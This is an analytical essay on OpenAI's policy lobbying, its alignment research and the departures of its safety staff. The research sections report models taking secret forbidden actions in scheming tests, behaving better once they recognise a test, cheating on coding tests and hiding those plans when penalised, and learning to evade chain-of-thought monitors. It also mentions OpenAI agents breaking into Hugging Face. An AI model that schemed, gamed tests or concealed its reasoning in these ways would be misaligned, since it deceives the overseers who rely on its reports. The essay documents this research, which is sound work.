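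OpenAI also hires people politicians already know. In September 2026 it put Jessica Schumer, a former Obama administration official and the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, in charge of policy and partnerships in the Northeast. Its new policy head for the Southeast once worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House. (Curi 2026, *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*)

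Campaign donations are harder to attribute to OpenAI. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), campaigns against state AI rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz support it. Campaign filings show that Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave Leading the Future $25 million in 2025 and gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump.

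OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026) that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity. It also said it did not direct Leading the Future or know how the group operated.

That September, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman and Brockman among donors who had together given more than $180 million to the industry's super PACs and "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors. Both this account and OpenAI's June statement may be right, because the statement did not mention dark money groups and the company could have started giving later. The total also combines donors with different aims. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation.

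Brockman's donations are not OpenAI's, and it would be unfair to treat them as company policy. But a legislator considering a state AI bill knows that OpenAI's president helps fund a group that may campaign against the bill's supporters. Legislators have to weigh the company's endorsement of some state bills against that knowledge. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* suggests that the two positions are compatible if the dispute is over which state rules to have.

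### The EU AI Act

In a 2022 document, written before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI told European officials that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although some uses of it might be. *Time* magazine published the document in June 2023 and reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the planned EU AI Act. The final Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by how they are used. OpenAI got what it wanted on this point, but Google and Microsoft had asked for much the same.

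The Act also includes a separate set of duties that OpenAI had not requested. They apply to general-purpose models and are stricter for the most powerful ones. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried unsuccessfully to replace these duties with self-regulation, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral.

OpenAI probably affected the EU's AI Act more by releasing ChatGPT than by lobbying. European governments were already drafting rules for general-purpose AI, but the European Parliament added much more demanding ones in the months after ChatGPT became famous. OpenAI had this influence towards stricter rules because it had a leading product. But this is hardly the kind of influence OpenAI meant in its Charter, since lawmakers were reacting to ChatGPT rather than following the company's advice.

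Once the rules existed, OpenAI made them a little easier to defend by signing the EU's code of practice, which Meta refused to sign. OpenAI says it was the first American company to sign the code.

### California and New York

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols before release, report incidents and hire outside auditors. It would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that such rules belonged at the federal level and that the bill would drive talent out of the state. According to Tech Policy Press, OpenAI lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom for a veto after the legislature passed the bill. Newsom vetoed it that September.

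Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and several of California's Democrats in Congress had also opposed the bill. Newsom's main stated objection, that it regulated models by their size and cost while ignoring how people used them, was not OpenAI's main argument. Newsom alone could veto the bill, and many people with more experience of California politics than OpenAI were asking him to. OpenAI might have made a difference by supporting the bill, as Anthropic cautiously did when it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

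Tech Policy Press points out that OpenAI's 2026 industrial policy proposals include audits and incident reporting, both of which were in the bill OpenAI had helped to defeat. It offers the sympathetic reading that OpenAI mostly objected to a state making the rules. That fits the company's 2024 letter but fits less well with its later support for state laws, unless the company changed its mind about states once Congress had failed to act.

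SB 53, a narrower bill from the same state senator, followed in 2025. That August OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with the state's rules if it had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with CAISI. The final law makes a much smaller concession by letting the state accept equivalent federal rules for incident reporting. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it in September, and OpenAI praised it afterwards. By 2026 OpenAI was listing SB 53 among the laws it had supported, without mentioning the exemption it had requested.

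New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's SB 53 and cut the highest fine from $30 million to $3 million. This gave OpenAI the matching state rules it wanted, but other technology companies had also pressed Hochul for changes, and copying a law California had already tested was an easy compromise.

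Curi writes that OpenAI "successfully influenced" both states' laws, but does not say which provisions the company changed. OpenAI's requests most clearly match the federal equivalence clause in California and the convergence of the two laws, neither of which requires developers to do more about risk. The push to have such laws came mainly from the legislators who wrote them and from a group of experts Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047.

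### The attempt to override state laws

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would shield participating companies from state AI rules. The Trump administration and much of the industry also wanted some form of federal pre-emption, in which Congress replaces or forbids state laws on a subject.

OpenAI had access, rich allies and a sympathetic president, but it did not get the law it wanted. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in May 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal them by executive order. SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

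OpenAI then adopted a strategy it calls reverse federalism. States pass closely matching laws, which gives companies something close to a national standard, and Congress later makes that standard federal law. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), published in July, OpenAI named the provisions it wanted other states to copy. These were California's published safety frameworks and risk assessments, the reporting of serious incidents, and the independent audits in Illinois' SB 315. Lehane warned against "policy creep" and argued that states should leave national security and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

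Reverse federalism can raise standards in states that would otherwise have none. It can also keep standards low, because on this view a state that goes further adds to the patchwork of state laws. Which effect is larger depends on whether states keep making the shared text stricter, as Illinois did by adding audits.

### The June 2026 blueprint

OpenAI's most detailed request to Congress is the federal framework it announced in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). Developers of the most capable models would have to assess them for severe risks, publish safety frameworks and reports, secure their weights, report serious incidents and hire an independent auditor every year. They would remain liable for severe harm. CAISI would test these models before release, and government agencies would stop using models that nobody had evaluated. Once this framework was in place,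 Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Khan (2026) examined what it would take to make each provision of the blueprint work. Her main criticism is that the provisions depend on things that don't exist yet. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and there is no pool of qualified auditors. Congress could override state laws in a day, but building the federal replacement would take years, and in the meantime neither might be working.

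OpenAI partly anticipated this. In the blueprint, compulsory testing begins only when CAISI has enough expertise, and pre-emption of state laws only once a comprehensive framework is "in place". But a framework can be in place on paper long before it works. Congress could fix this with a single clause that keeps state laws in force until CAISI has shown it can do the tests.

Khan's second complaint is that CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not stop a release, and that if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The rule would therefore constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response, which might embarrass a company into caution. But disclosure and later lawsuits are poor protection against an irreversible catastrophe.

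The blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. Khan compares this with a 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years later, officials still hadn't settled what counts as a reportable incident. The blueprint also lets developers cut trade secrets and security details from their public reports. Khan wants them to file a full version with a regulator, which could then check what they removed.

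She credits OpenAI with offering one of the first comprehensive frameworks from any frontier developer, and considers the whistleblower and transparency provisions relatively easy to enact. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published a plan that would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail its tests. Frontier companies evidently don't all ask for the same rules, even when they have similar models and worries.

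OpenAI also disagreed with the White House over who should evaluate advanced models. An executive order issued the same week put the National Security Agency in charge, but OpenAI wanted CAISI, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, to do it. Farrell reports that Altman nonetheless wrote that the order "gets the balance right". Lehane told Politico that the company would try to get the job moved to CAISI.

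### The September endorsements

By 9 September 2026, OpenAI's Lehane was calling for mandatory national rules before Congress adjourned and had endorsed four California bills, some of which the company had previously declined to back. He attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities. OpenAI had also been embarrassed that summer when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and opposing safety bills had become harder to defend.

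Only one of the bills, SB 1119, places its main duties on businesses like OpenAI. It requires age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots used by children. SB 813 sets up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. AB 1864 makes companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, follow federal screening standards.

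The endorsements still marked a change from July, when Lehane had wanted states to keep to a short list of shared provisions and leave technical reviews to federal experts. In September, he wrote that matching each other's laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place" and welcomed a California system for independent assessment until Congress created a national one. Because the legislature had already voted, the endorsements are better evidence of how OpenAI's position was changing than of its influence.

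### The White House accord and "speed limits"

On 29 September 2026 a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). In December six companies, including OpenAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

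The accord gave OpenAI the independent audits it had been requesting since at least June. But Illinois' bill already included audits, and the other companies accepted the same commitments. OpenAI had also asked for binding rules, but the accord is voluntary, and the federal government was still relying mainly on promises three years after the first White House commitments.

The company's next campaign was for "speed limits", which Lehane described in *OpenAI's post-election power play* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) as mandatory safeguards that would keep people in control of the most powerful systems. OpenAI planned to press for them between November's elections and the start of the new Congress in January, when it expected Washington to be harsher. Its other aims included better public relations for data centres, which it now wanted people to call "AI compute campuses". Altman and Brockman's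 proposal at the end of November to limit superintelligence grew out of the same campaign.

Congress had passed none of this by early December, so there was no federal law on frontier safety and none overriding state laws. SB 53 was in force in California, New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect in January 2027, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025.

Three major proposals were before Congress, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. OpenAI had wanted the Commerce Department to do this work, but the institute that became CAISI had been there since the Biden administration. The bills' sponsors went against OpenAI's blueprint on blocking releases and on state law. One proposal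 would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but other developers and many campaigners had been calling for a slowdown too.

### Is it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the rules or the regulator to serve its own interests. Critics have accused OpenAI of seeking it since Altman's licensing proposal, because a large company can afford a licence more easily than a new competitor can. In October 2026 the Trump administration used a similar argument against AI companies that wanted an antitrust exemption so they could slow down together. It dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

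Lehane replies that the present system is worse, because the leading labs largely write their own rules. He argues that mandatory standards and independent checks would replace this "private governance" with a system voters can control. He wants the strictest duties to apply only to the few rich labs with the most capable models, and he opposes using those duties to restrict open models.

This is a good answer to the charge of shutting out small companies. A law that applies to about five developers does little harm to a start-up nowhere near the frontier, although Khan notes that the start-up would face the costs as soon as it got close. If OpenAI had wanted only to avoid regulation, it could have kept quiet, since there was no federal law.

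The reply is weaker on who would control the tests. Under the blueprint, CAISI would develop its measurements of recursive self-improvement together with the developers, using data they supply and staff it would often have to hire from them. Whoever defines the measurements largely decides which models count as dangerous, so a legislature could pass a neutral law and still end up with the industry's standards. This influence would depend heavily on being at the frontier, because a campaign group has no unreleased models for CAISI to measure.

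Government can't avoid the problem by keeping the companies out, because much of the expertise is inside them. Khan proposes that CAISI publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over what the methods contain. She also asks whether government staff could assess about five developers directly, instead of relying on auditors whom the developers pay. OpenAI's blueprint makes CAISI responsible for the methods but does not require outside validation, and it has no conflict-of-interest rules for staff who move between the agency and the companies.

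## Alignment research and who adopted it

Developers can adopt another company's method for making AI safer without a law requiring it. OpenAI's most widely used alignment method began with video games and simulated robots, although the company has said that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models.

### How RLHF works

Many of the things people want from AI are hard to define in code. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. It isn't clear how to write a formula that scores egg-scrambling, and a crude one may reward the robot for the wrong thing. But most people can watch two attempts and say which is better. RLHF uses these judgements as follows:

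1. The AI system makes many attempts at a task.
2. People compare pairs of attempts and pick the better one in each pair.
3. Researchers train a second model, the reward model, to give each attempt a score that predicts what people pick.
4. The AI system learns by trial and error to get high scores from the reward model.

The researchers can then collect comparisons of the new attempts and repeat the process.

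If the reward model gives two attempts the scores a and b, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and scores of 2 and 1 mean a 73% chance. When people's choices differ from the predictions, training adjusts the scores. Elo ratings work in much the same way.

The reward model saves a lot of human effort. In the 2017 experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the system did. The system learned most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks with 15 minutes to five hours of human feedback, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

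OpenAI did not have a leading language model when the 2017 paper came out, and released its first GPT model a year later. Three of the paper's six authors worked at DeepMind. Christiano and colleagues built on older research and describe their main contribution as scaling human feedback up to modern neural networks. Other researchers were using the method before ChatGPT existed. For example, *B-Pref* (2021), a set of standard tests for learning from preferences, uses the 2017 paper's formula.

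### From simulated robots to chatbots

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers for GPT-3 to imitate, and then to rank the model's own answers. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model.

The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers over GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters over the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When a task required the model to stick to a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

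InstructGPT's safety gains were mixed. It generated about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but more than GPT-3 when told to be as biased as possible. RLHF had made the model better at following users' instructions, including harmful ones.

OpenAI's position helped it develop InstructGPT, because most of the training prompts came from customers trying out its models. But the small version of InstructGPT also succeeded, so the method did not require a model as large as GPT-3.

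Anthropic published work on training an assistant with RLHF a month after OpenAI did. DeepMind used the method for its chatbot Sparrow in September 2022, and Meta used it for Llama 2 in 2023, with over a million human comparisons. DeepMind and Anthropic hardly needed OpenAI's publications to learn about the method. DeepMind had co-invented it, and Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. Meta is the clearest case of a rival learning from OpenAI's publications.

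Ouyang and colleagues suggested that developers may not adopt an alignment method if it makes a model worse at other tasks, a drawback known as an "alignment tax". RLHF had a low alignment tax and made the product more pleasant to use, so competitors would have wanted it even if they didn't care about safety.

Researchers without a frontier model soon improved on RLHF. In May 2023 a Stanford group published direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on people's choices without a separate reward model. The group tested it on models with up to six billion parameters, and a year later Meta used it to train Llama 3.

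### Did RLHF speed up the race?

Some people who worry about AI risk think RLHF did more harm than good because it made language models more useful. When InstructGPT came out, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* recommended the work even to people who cared only about capabilities, since a far smaller model could now match a large one. In a discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as an extra $10 billion invested in capabilities research would have.

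Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's lead author, had argued that RLHF mattered little commercially because imitating good answers works nearly as well. OpenAI's data suggests a larger difference. InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons with a baseline that OpenAI had trained by imitation alone. However, the critic's estimate leaves out that ChatGPT was also free and easy to use.

A more convincing reply is that somebody else would have used RLHF on language models anyway. A participant in the same discussion credits ChatGPT to a team led by John Schulman, an OpenAI researcher who specialised in reinforcement learning, and says he would "pretty obviously do this or something else equally good". This is plausible, but by the same reasoning OpenAI's alignment researchers deserve less credit for making chatbots safer.

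Christiano also never meant RLHF to be the final answer. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* quotes him calling it a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder problems. One of these is how to supervise an AI system whose work people can't judge.

### Can a weak supervisor train a stronger model?

People who can compare two short answers may not be able to compare two programs that are each a million lines long. In December 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company closed the following May, published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an experiment on this problem. The team used a small model in place of the human supervisor and GPT-4 in place of the superhuman AI.

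The researchers trained a model about as capable as GPT-2 on the correct answers to a set of tasks. They then used it to label new examples, on which it made many mistakes, and trained GPT-4 on those labels. They compared the result with a GPT-4 trained on correct answers.

If the small model gets 60% of questions right, GPT-4 trained on correct answers gets 90%, and GPT-4 trained on the small model's answers gets 84%, then the weakly supervised GPT-4 has recovered 24 of the 30 missing points, or 80% of the gap. OpenAI got nearly this result on language tasks when it also trained GPT-4 to favor its own answers over the small model's. But training on the small model's answers alone recovered only about 10% of the gap in predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task that matters for RLHF.

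Using GPT-4 made the experiment more striking because the model was so much more capable than its teacher. But OpenAI also released code, and within six months EleutherAI had run similar experiments with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a half-billion-parameter teacher. EleutherAI found the same basic effect on most tasks, although the refinements it tried added little. Other researchers took up the question, but it is much less clear that any developer trains its products this way.

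### Teaching models to apply written rules

In December 2024 OpenAI published deliberative alignment, a method for reasoning models. OpenAI gives a model safety rules along with a request, and the model writes out how the rules apply before it answers. A second model picks the best responses. OpenAI then trains the model on those responses with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall the rules. Reinforcement learning follows.

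On StrongREJECT, which tests how well models resist attempts to trick them into giving harmful answers, o1 scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o didn't reason before answering, so part of the gain may come from reasoning in general.

In 2022 Anthropic had already trained models to criticise their own answers against written principles, a method it called constitutional AI. OpenAI's main addition was to have the model reason about the rules while answering. Academics then tried something similar on open models. In April 2025, STAR-1 trained small models derived from DeepSeek's R1 on just 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety policies, and reported an average safety improvement of 40%.

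OpenAI and Apollo Research later used deliberative alignment against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its users or developers would reject. They taught o3 and o4-mini a short set of rules against deception and tested the models in situations where they could gain by deceiving people. o3 took secret forbidden actions in 13% of tests before the training and 0.4% after it. For o4-mini, the rate fell from 8.7% to 0.3%.

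The true improvement may be smaller, because after training the models recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this recognition itself made them behave better.

Apollo did not need OpenAI's help to show, in December 2024, that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would all scheme in some artificial situations. But it could not have retrained o3 without OpenAI, so the retraining is one of the better examples of safety research that depended on working with the owner of a leading model.

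### Reading a model's reasoning

In March 2025 OpenAI reported that it had caught a reasoning model cheating on programming tasks during training. The model sometimes made a program quit early so that the tests appeared to pass. GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 95% of such cheating when it could read the reasoning model's chain of thought, and 60% when it could see only the actions.

The researchers then tried penalising the model for writing down plans to cheat. It kept cheating but stopped writing them down. They advised developers not to train the chain of thought to look good.

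That July, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities and government institutes published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They called the ability to read models' reasoning a fragile opportunity and asked developers to measure and protect it. This is strong evidence that the idea had spread, but weaker evidence that OpenAI was the source. The first two authors worked at the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo. Google DeepMind had proposed automatic monitoring of chains of thought in its safety framework in February 2025, and outside researchers had been discussing the idea since at least 2022.

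Anthropic also showed that models' written reasoning could be incomplete. In April 2025 it gave models hints about the answers to test questions and checked whether their written reasoning mentioned the hints they used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned them about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%.

OpenAI's frontier status mattered here partly because the company hid o1-preview's full chain of thought. When the model came out, hardly anyone outside OpenAI could read a leading reasoning model's full chain of thought. DeepSeek published R1's weights and reasoning four months later, and outsiders could then do much of the same research.

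Monitoring models' chains of thought may not stay useful. OpenAI reported early in 2026 that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, which was reassuring because such models would also struggle to hide their plans. By September Pachocki was writing that models were getting better at manipulating their reasoning and could do more without writing anything down. He added that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise.

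### The exchange with Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) called this the first major exercise of its kind. Both companies relaxed some of their safeguards so the tests could run.

OpenAI's part included 13 scenarios it had designed with Apollo to tempt models to scheme. In one, an AI agent gets access to a restricted tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it, and then discovers that using it would produce a much better result. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times per model. Its o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 schemed least, and there was almost no difference between the two companies' models overall.

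The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of factual questions when they had no web access. OpenAI's o3 answered more often, so it gave more correct answers and also more made-up ones. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models but was concerned about how easily people could misuse GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

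The exchange probably changed little about either company's research. OpenAI wrote that the problems Anthropic found generally matched its existing priorities. Much of the testing also didn't require a frontier developer, since OpenAI tested Claude through the public API. But the two competitors publicly reported each other's failures, which makes it harder for either to keep quiet about its own.

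A year later, in the summer of 2026, Anthropic was still testing other companies' models. It ran at least 14 models from six developers, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, through simulations of AI agents misbehaving.

### New results in 2026

One of OpenAI's most important alignment results of 2026 concerns generalisation, or whether good behaviour learned in one setting carries over to others. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) supplemented a model's normal training with a small number of conversations about traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The model did better on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception and cheating, than a model that had the same amount of training without those conversations.

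A model that practised these traits only in conversations about health also became less deceptive elsewhere. The trained models were harder to push into bad behaviour too. However, in the experiment where the researchers retrained models to give bad medical advice, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might explain some of the resistance.

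OpenAI's studies of emergent misalignment grew out of a discovery made outside the company. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues, mostly outside the big companies, trained GPT-4o to give users insecure code without warning them. The model then began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. They had only rented access to GPT-4o, and they found a similar effect in an open model from Alibaba.

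OpenAI also tested an idea from Tice and colleagues, who had trained models of about seven billion parameters on documents about AI systems behaving well or badly, and found that the models tended to behave like the systems in those documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of the bad documents tended to disappear after reasoning training, and that the good documents made little difference in more realistic tests. OpenAI published these as early negative results, which could keep other researchers from relying on a method whose effects may not last through the training companies use for their products.

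Measuring alignment is still an unsolved problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that actively look for bad behaviour, and explains where each method falls short. Few of these 2026 results have had time to spread, and their main users so far are OpenAI's own teams.

### Why counting papers misleads

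Delaney, Guest and Williams counted 80 papers on safe AI development published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind between January 2022 and July 2024. Any ranking of the companies by their share of such a total depends heavily on what counts as a safety paper and who gets credit for it.

The share of OpenAI's research that counts as safety work depends on the definition. OpenAI listed nine items on its research page between 21 October and 6 November 2026. Only one, about detecting misaligned models, is plainly alignment research. A broader definition would also include an update to a system card, an article on securing training systems and a project that found 948 flaws in Linux, bringing the total to four. Counting only formal papers would miss the many alignment results that OpenAI publishes as "informal updates" on a separate blog.

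Credit is just as hard to assign. The 2017 RLHF paper belongs equally to OpenAI and DeepMind. Two InstructGPT authors had moved to other organisations by the time the paper came out, one of them to Anthropic.

InstructGPT had more than 10,000 citations by 2025, far more than most alignment papers, but citation counts don't separate use for safety from other uses. Many of those citations came from researchers who wanted a better chatbot. A paper with 50 citations might do more for safety if it persuaded three developers to drop a dangerous training method.

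### Money and access for outside researchers

OpenAI can also influence research by paying for it. Its main programmes for safety and related research are small by the company's standards.

| Start | Programme | Amount | Recipients and terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Democratic Inputs to AI | $1 million | Ten teams, $100,000 each |
| 2023 | AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million, with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and philanthropists | Independent researchers |
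| 2023 | Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million, with Eric Schmidt | Universities, nonprofits and individuals, $100,000 to $2 million each; $150,000 for graduate students |
| 2026 | The Alignment Project | $7.5 million | Independent alignment researchers, chosen through the UK's AI Security Institute |

OpenAI gives approved researchers up to $1,000 of credit to use its models, which is enough for a small experiment. For comparison, Altman said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI says a much bigger offer of free access, for 100,000 academics, is meant for science in general.

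A funder needs money to make grants like these, but not a frontier model. The foundation then called Open Philanthropy announced $40 million for technical safety research in 2025, several times what OpenAI gave to the Alignment Project. Anthropic had also backed the Alignment Project before OpenAI did.

Only developers can give access to their unreleased models. In November 2026 OpenAI chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to work inside the company as assessors (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Transluce, a nonprofit, published its terms. For six weeks from early December, its staff can study OpenAI's alignment tests, many records from past training and at least one model that only OpenAI uses, and can read the models' raw chains of thought.

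Transluce accepts no payment for its embedded assessment pilot with OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve the staff and can request cuts to the public report. The assessors can't publish results about internal-only models, even though those give the best warning of what is coming. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should help readers judge how much the restrictions mattered.

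### Did the best work need the best models?

OpenAI's claim about its best safety work is partly right, because some methods do fail on weak models. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether GPT-3 models could remove offensive words from sentences by following written feedback. The largest model succeeded 38.5% of the time and the smallest 1% of the time, so testing only the smallest would have made the method look useless. The negative result on training documents also suggests that findings from small, simple models may not hold for models that companies have trained to reason.

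But renting access to a capable model is often enough for alignment research. The offensive-words study used models that OpenAI offered through its API, as did Betley's group when it discovered emergent misalignment. Direct preference optimisation needed only small models. Even the scheming scenarios in the exchange with Anthropic came mostly from work on OpenAI's smaller reasoning models.

Owning a leading model matters most when researchers have to change how it is trained or observe it during training. The anti-scheming work and the study of penalised reasoning both required such access. But OpenAI could give that access to outsiders, as it did with Apollo, and several other companies could have supplied a suitable model by 2025. The Charter's case is therefore stronger for having a cautious developer at the frontier than for having OpenAI there in particular.

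OpenAI also set itself a harder test in the same 2023 document where it credited its most capable models, saying it was important for the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to increase. More than three years later, Pachocki warned that progress in alignment that generalises might not sufficiently outpace progress in intelligence. He also expected limits on how far developers could trust their monitoring to increasingly hold back AI development.

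## Departures and the testimony of former staff

Many of the people behind OpenAI's best-known alignment research no longer work there. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who both worked on the 2017 RLHF paper, left around the end of 2020, and both leaders of the Superalignment team left in May 2024. Departures like these matter to the Charter's strategy because a leading position helps safety only if someone inside the company wants to use it for that purpose and has the authority to do so.

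### What former staff can and can't know

Former employees can report things that no outside test would reveal, such as whether a team got the computing power managers had promised it. They know much less about whether OpenAI changed a rival's behaviour. Their testimony is therefore mainly evidence about how OpenAI treated safety internally.

People who leave unhappy are more likely to speak out. If a safety team of 100 loses ten people and four of them criticise the company, reporters will hear four complaints and nothing from the 90 who stayed. The 90 may be content, or may be keeping quiet to protect their jobs and shares. Some critics also have a grievance about how they were treated, or work for a competitor.

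Former staff can also be honest but mistaken. Barkett and colleagues describe "structural secrecy", in which the ordinary division of labour keeps safety information from reaching decision-makers without anyone hiding it. They cite the public departures of safety researchers as evidence that this happens at AI companies. But structural secrecy also limits what those researchers can know, since one of them may believe that leaders ignored a warning which the leaders never received.

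Testimony is more convincing when it goes against the speaker's own interests. Former OpenAI staff have given some testimony of this kind, both for and against the company.

### The group that founded Anthropic

In December 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues, including his sister Daniela, who ran safety and policy. They founded Anthropic the following year. Another founder was Jack Clark, who as OpenAI's head of policy had argued with Connor Leahy about GPT-2. Dario Amodei has since said that the group believed in making models bigger but thought serious safety work had to accompany this. He also said that it was unproductive to keep arguing with somebody else's vision.

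*Empire of AI*, a book by the journalist Karen Hao, gives a harsher account. According to Fortune (2025), the book reports that the siblings described Altman's tactics to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". This complaint is more about trust in Altman than about any safety procedure, though the two are hard to separate because he runs the company.

The group that left over safety had helped put OpenAI at the frontier. According to Hao, Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up its language models as fast as possible and then wait before releasing them. He insisted on using all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer for GPT-3, although some colleagues preferred a more gradual approach. When the group left, it took what it had learned to a new competitor.

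### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a board member, led the effort, according to Fortune (2024). More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

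The evidence is mixed on whether the dispute was about safety. Emmett Shear, who briefly served as chief executive, said the board had not acted over any specific safety disagreement. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in May 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

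All three statements may be true. A board that can't rely on what it hears about safety can't supervise safety, even if it has no complaint about a particular model. Tech Brew reported that the investigation produced no written report, so outsiders can't check WilmerHale's reasoning.

The crisis showed that OpenAI's success had made it hard for the board to use its power. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and Microsoft could offer all of them jobs. A small nonprofit laboratory could have replaced its director with much less at stake. NPR (2024) reported that, six months later, two former directors wrote in *The Economist* that regulation was needed to tame market forces. They had an incentive to blame the system for their failure, but they also knew better than almost anyone how little the board could do.

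### The losses of 2024

The table gives the reasons that seven people offered for leaving in 2024.

| 2024 | Person | Stated reason | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher | Had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly near AGI | Founded a forecasting nonprofit |
| May | Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist | A project that meant a lot to him personally | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a start-up |
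| May | Jan Leike, co-leader of Superalignment | Safety had come second to products | Anthropic |
| August | John Schulman, co-founder | Wanted to focus on alignment and hands-on research | Anthropic |
| September | Mira Murati, chief technology officer | Wanted time for her own exploration | Founded Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up |
| October | Miles Brundage, adviser on AGI readiness | Wanted independence and more freedom to publish | Nonprofit policy work |
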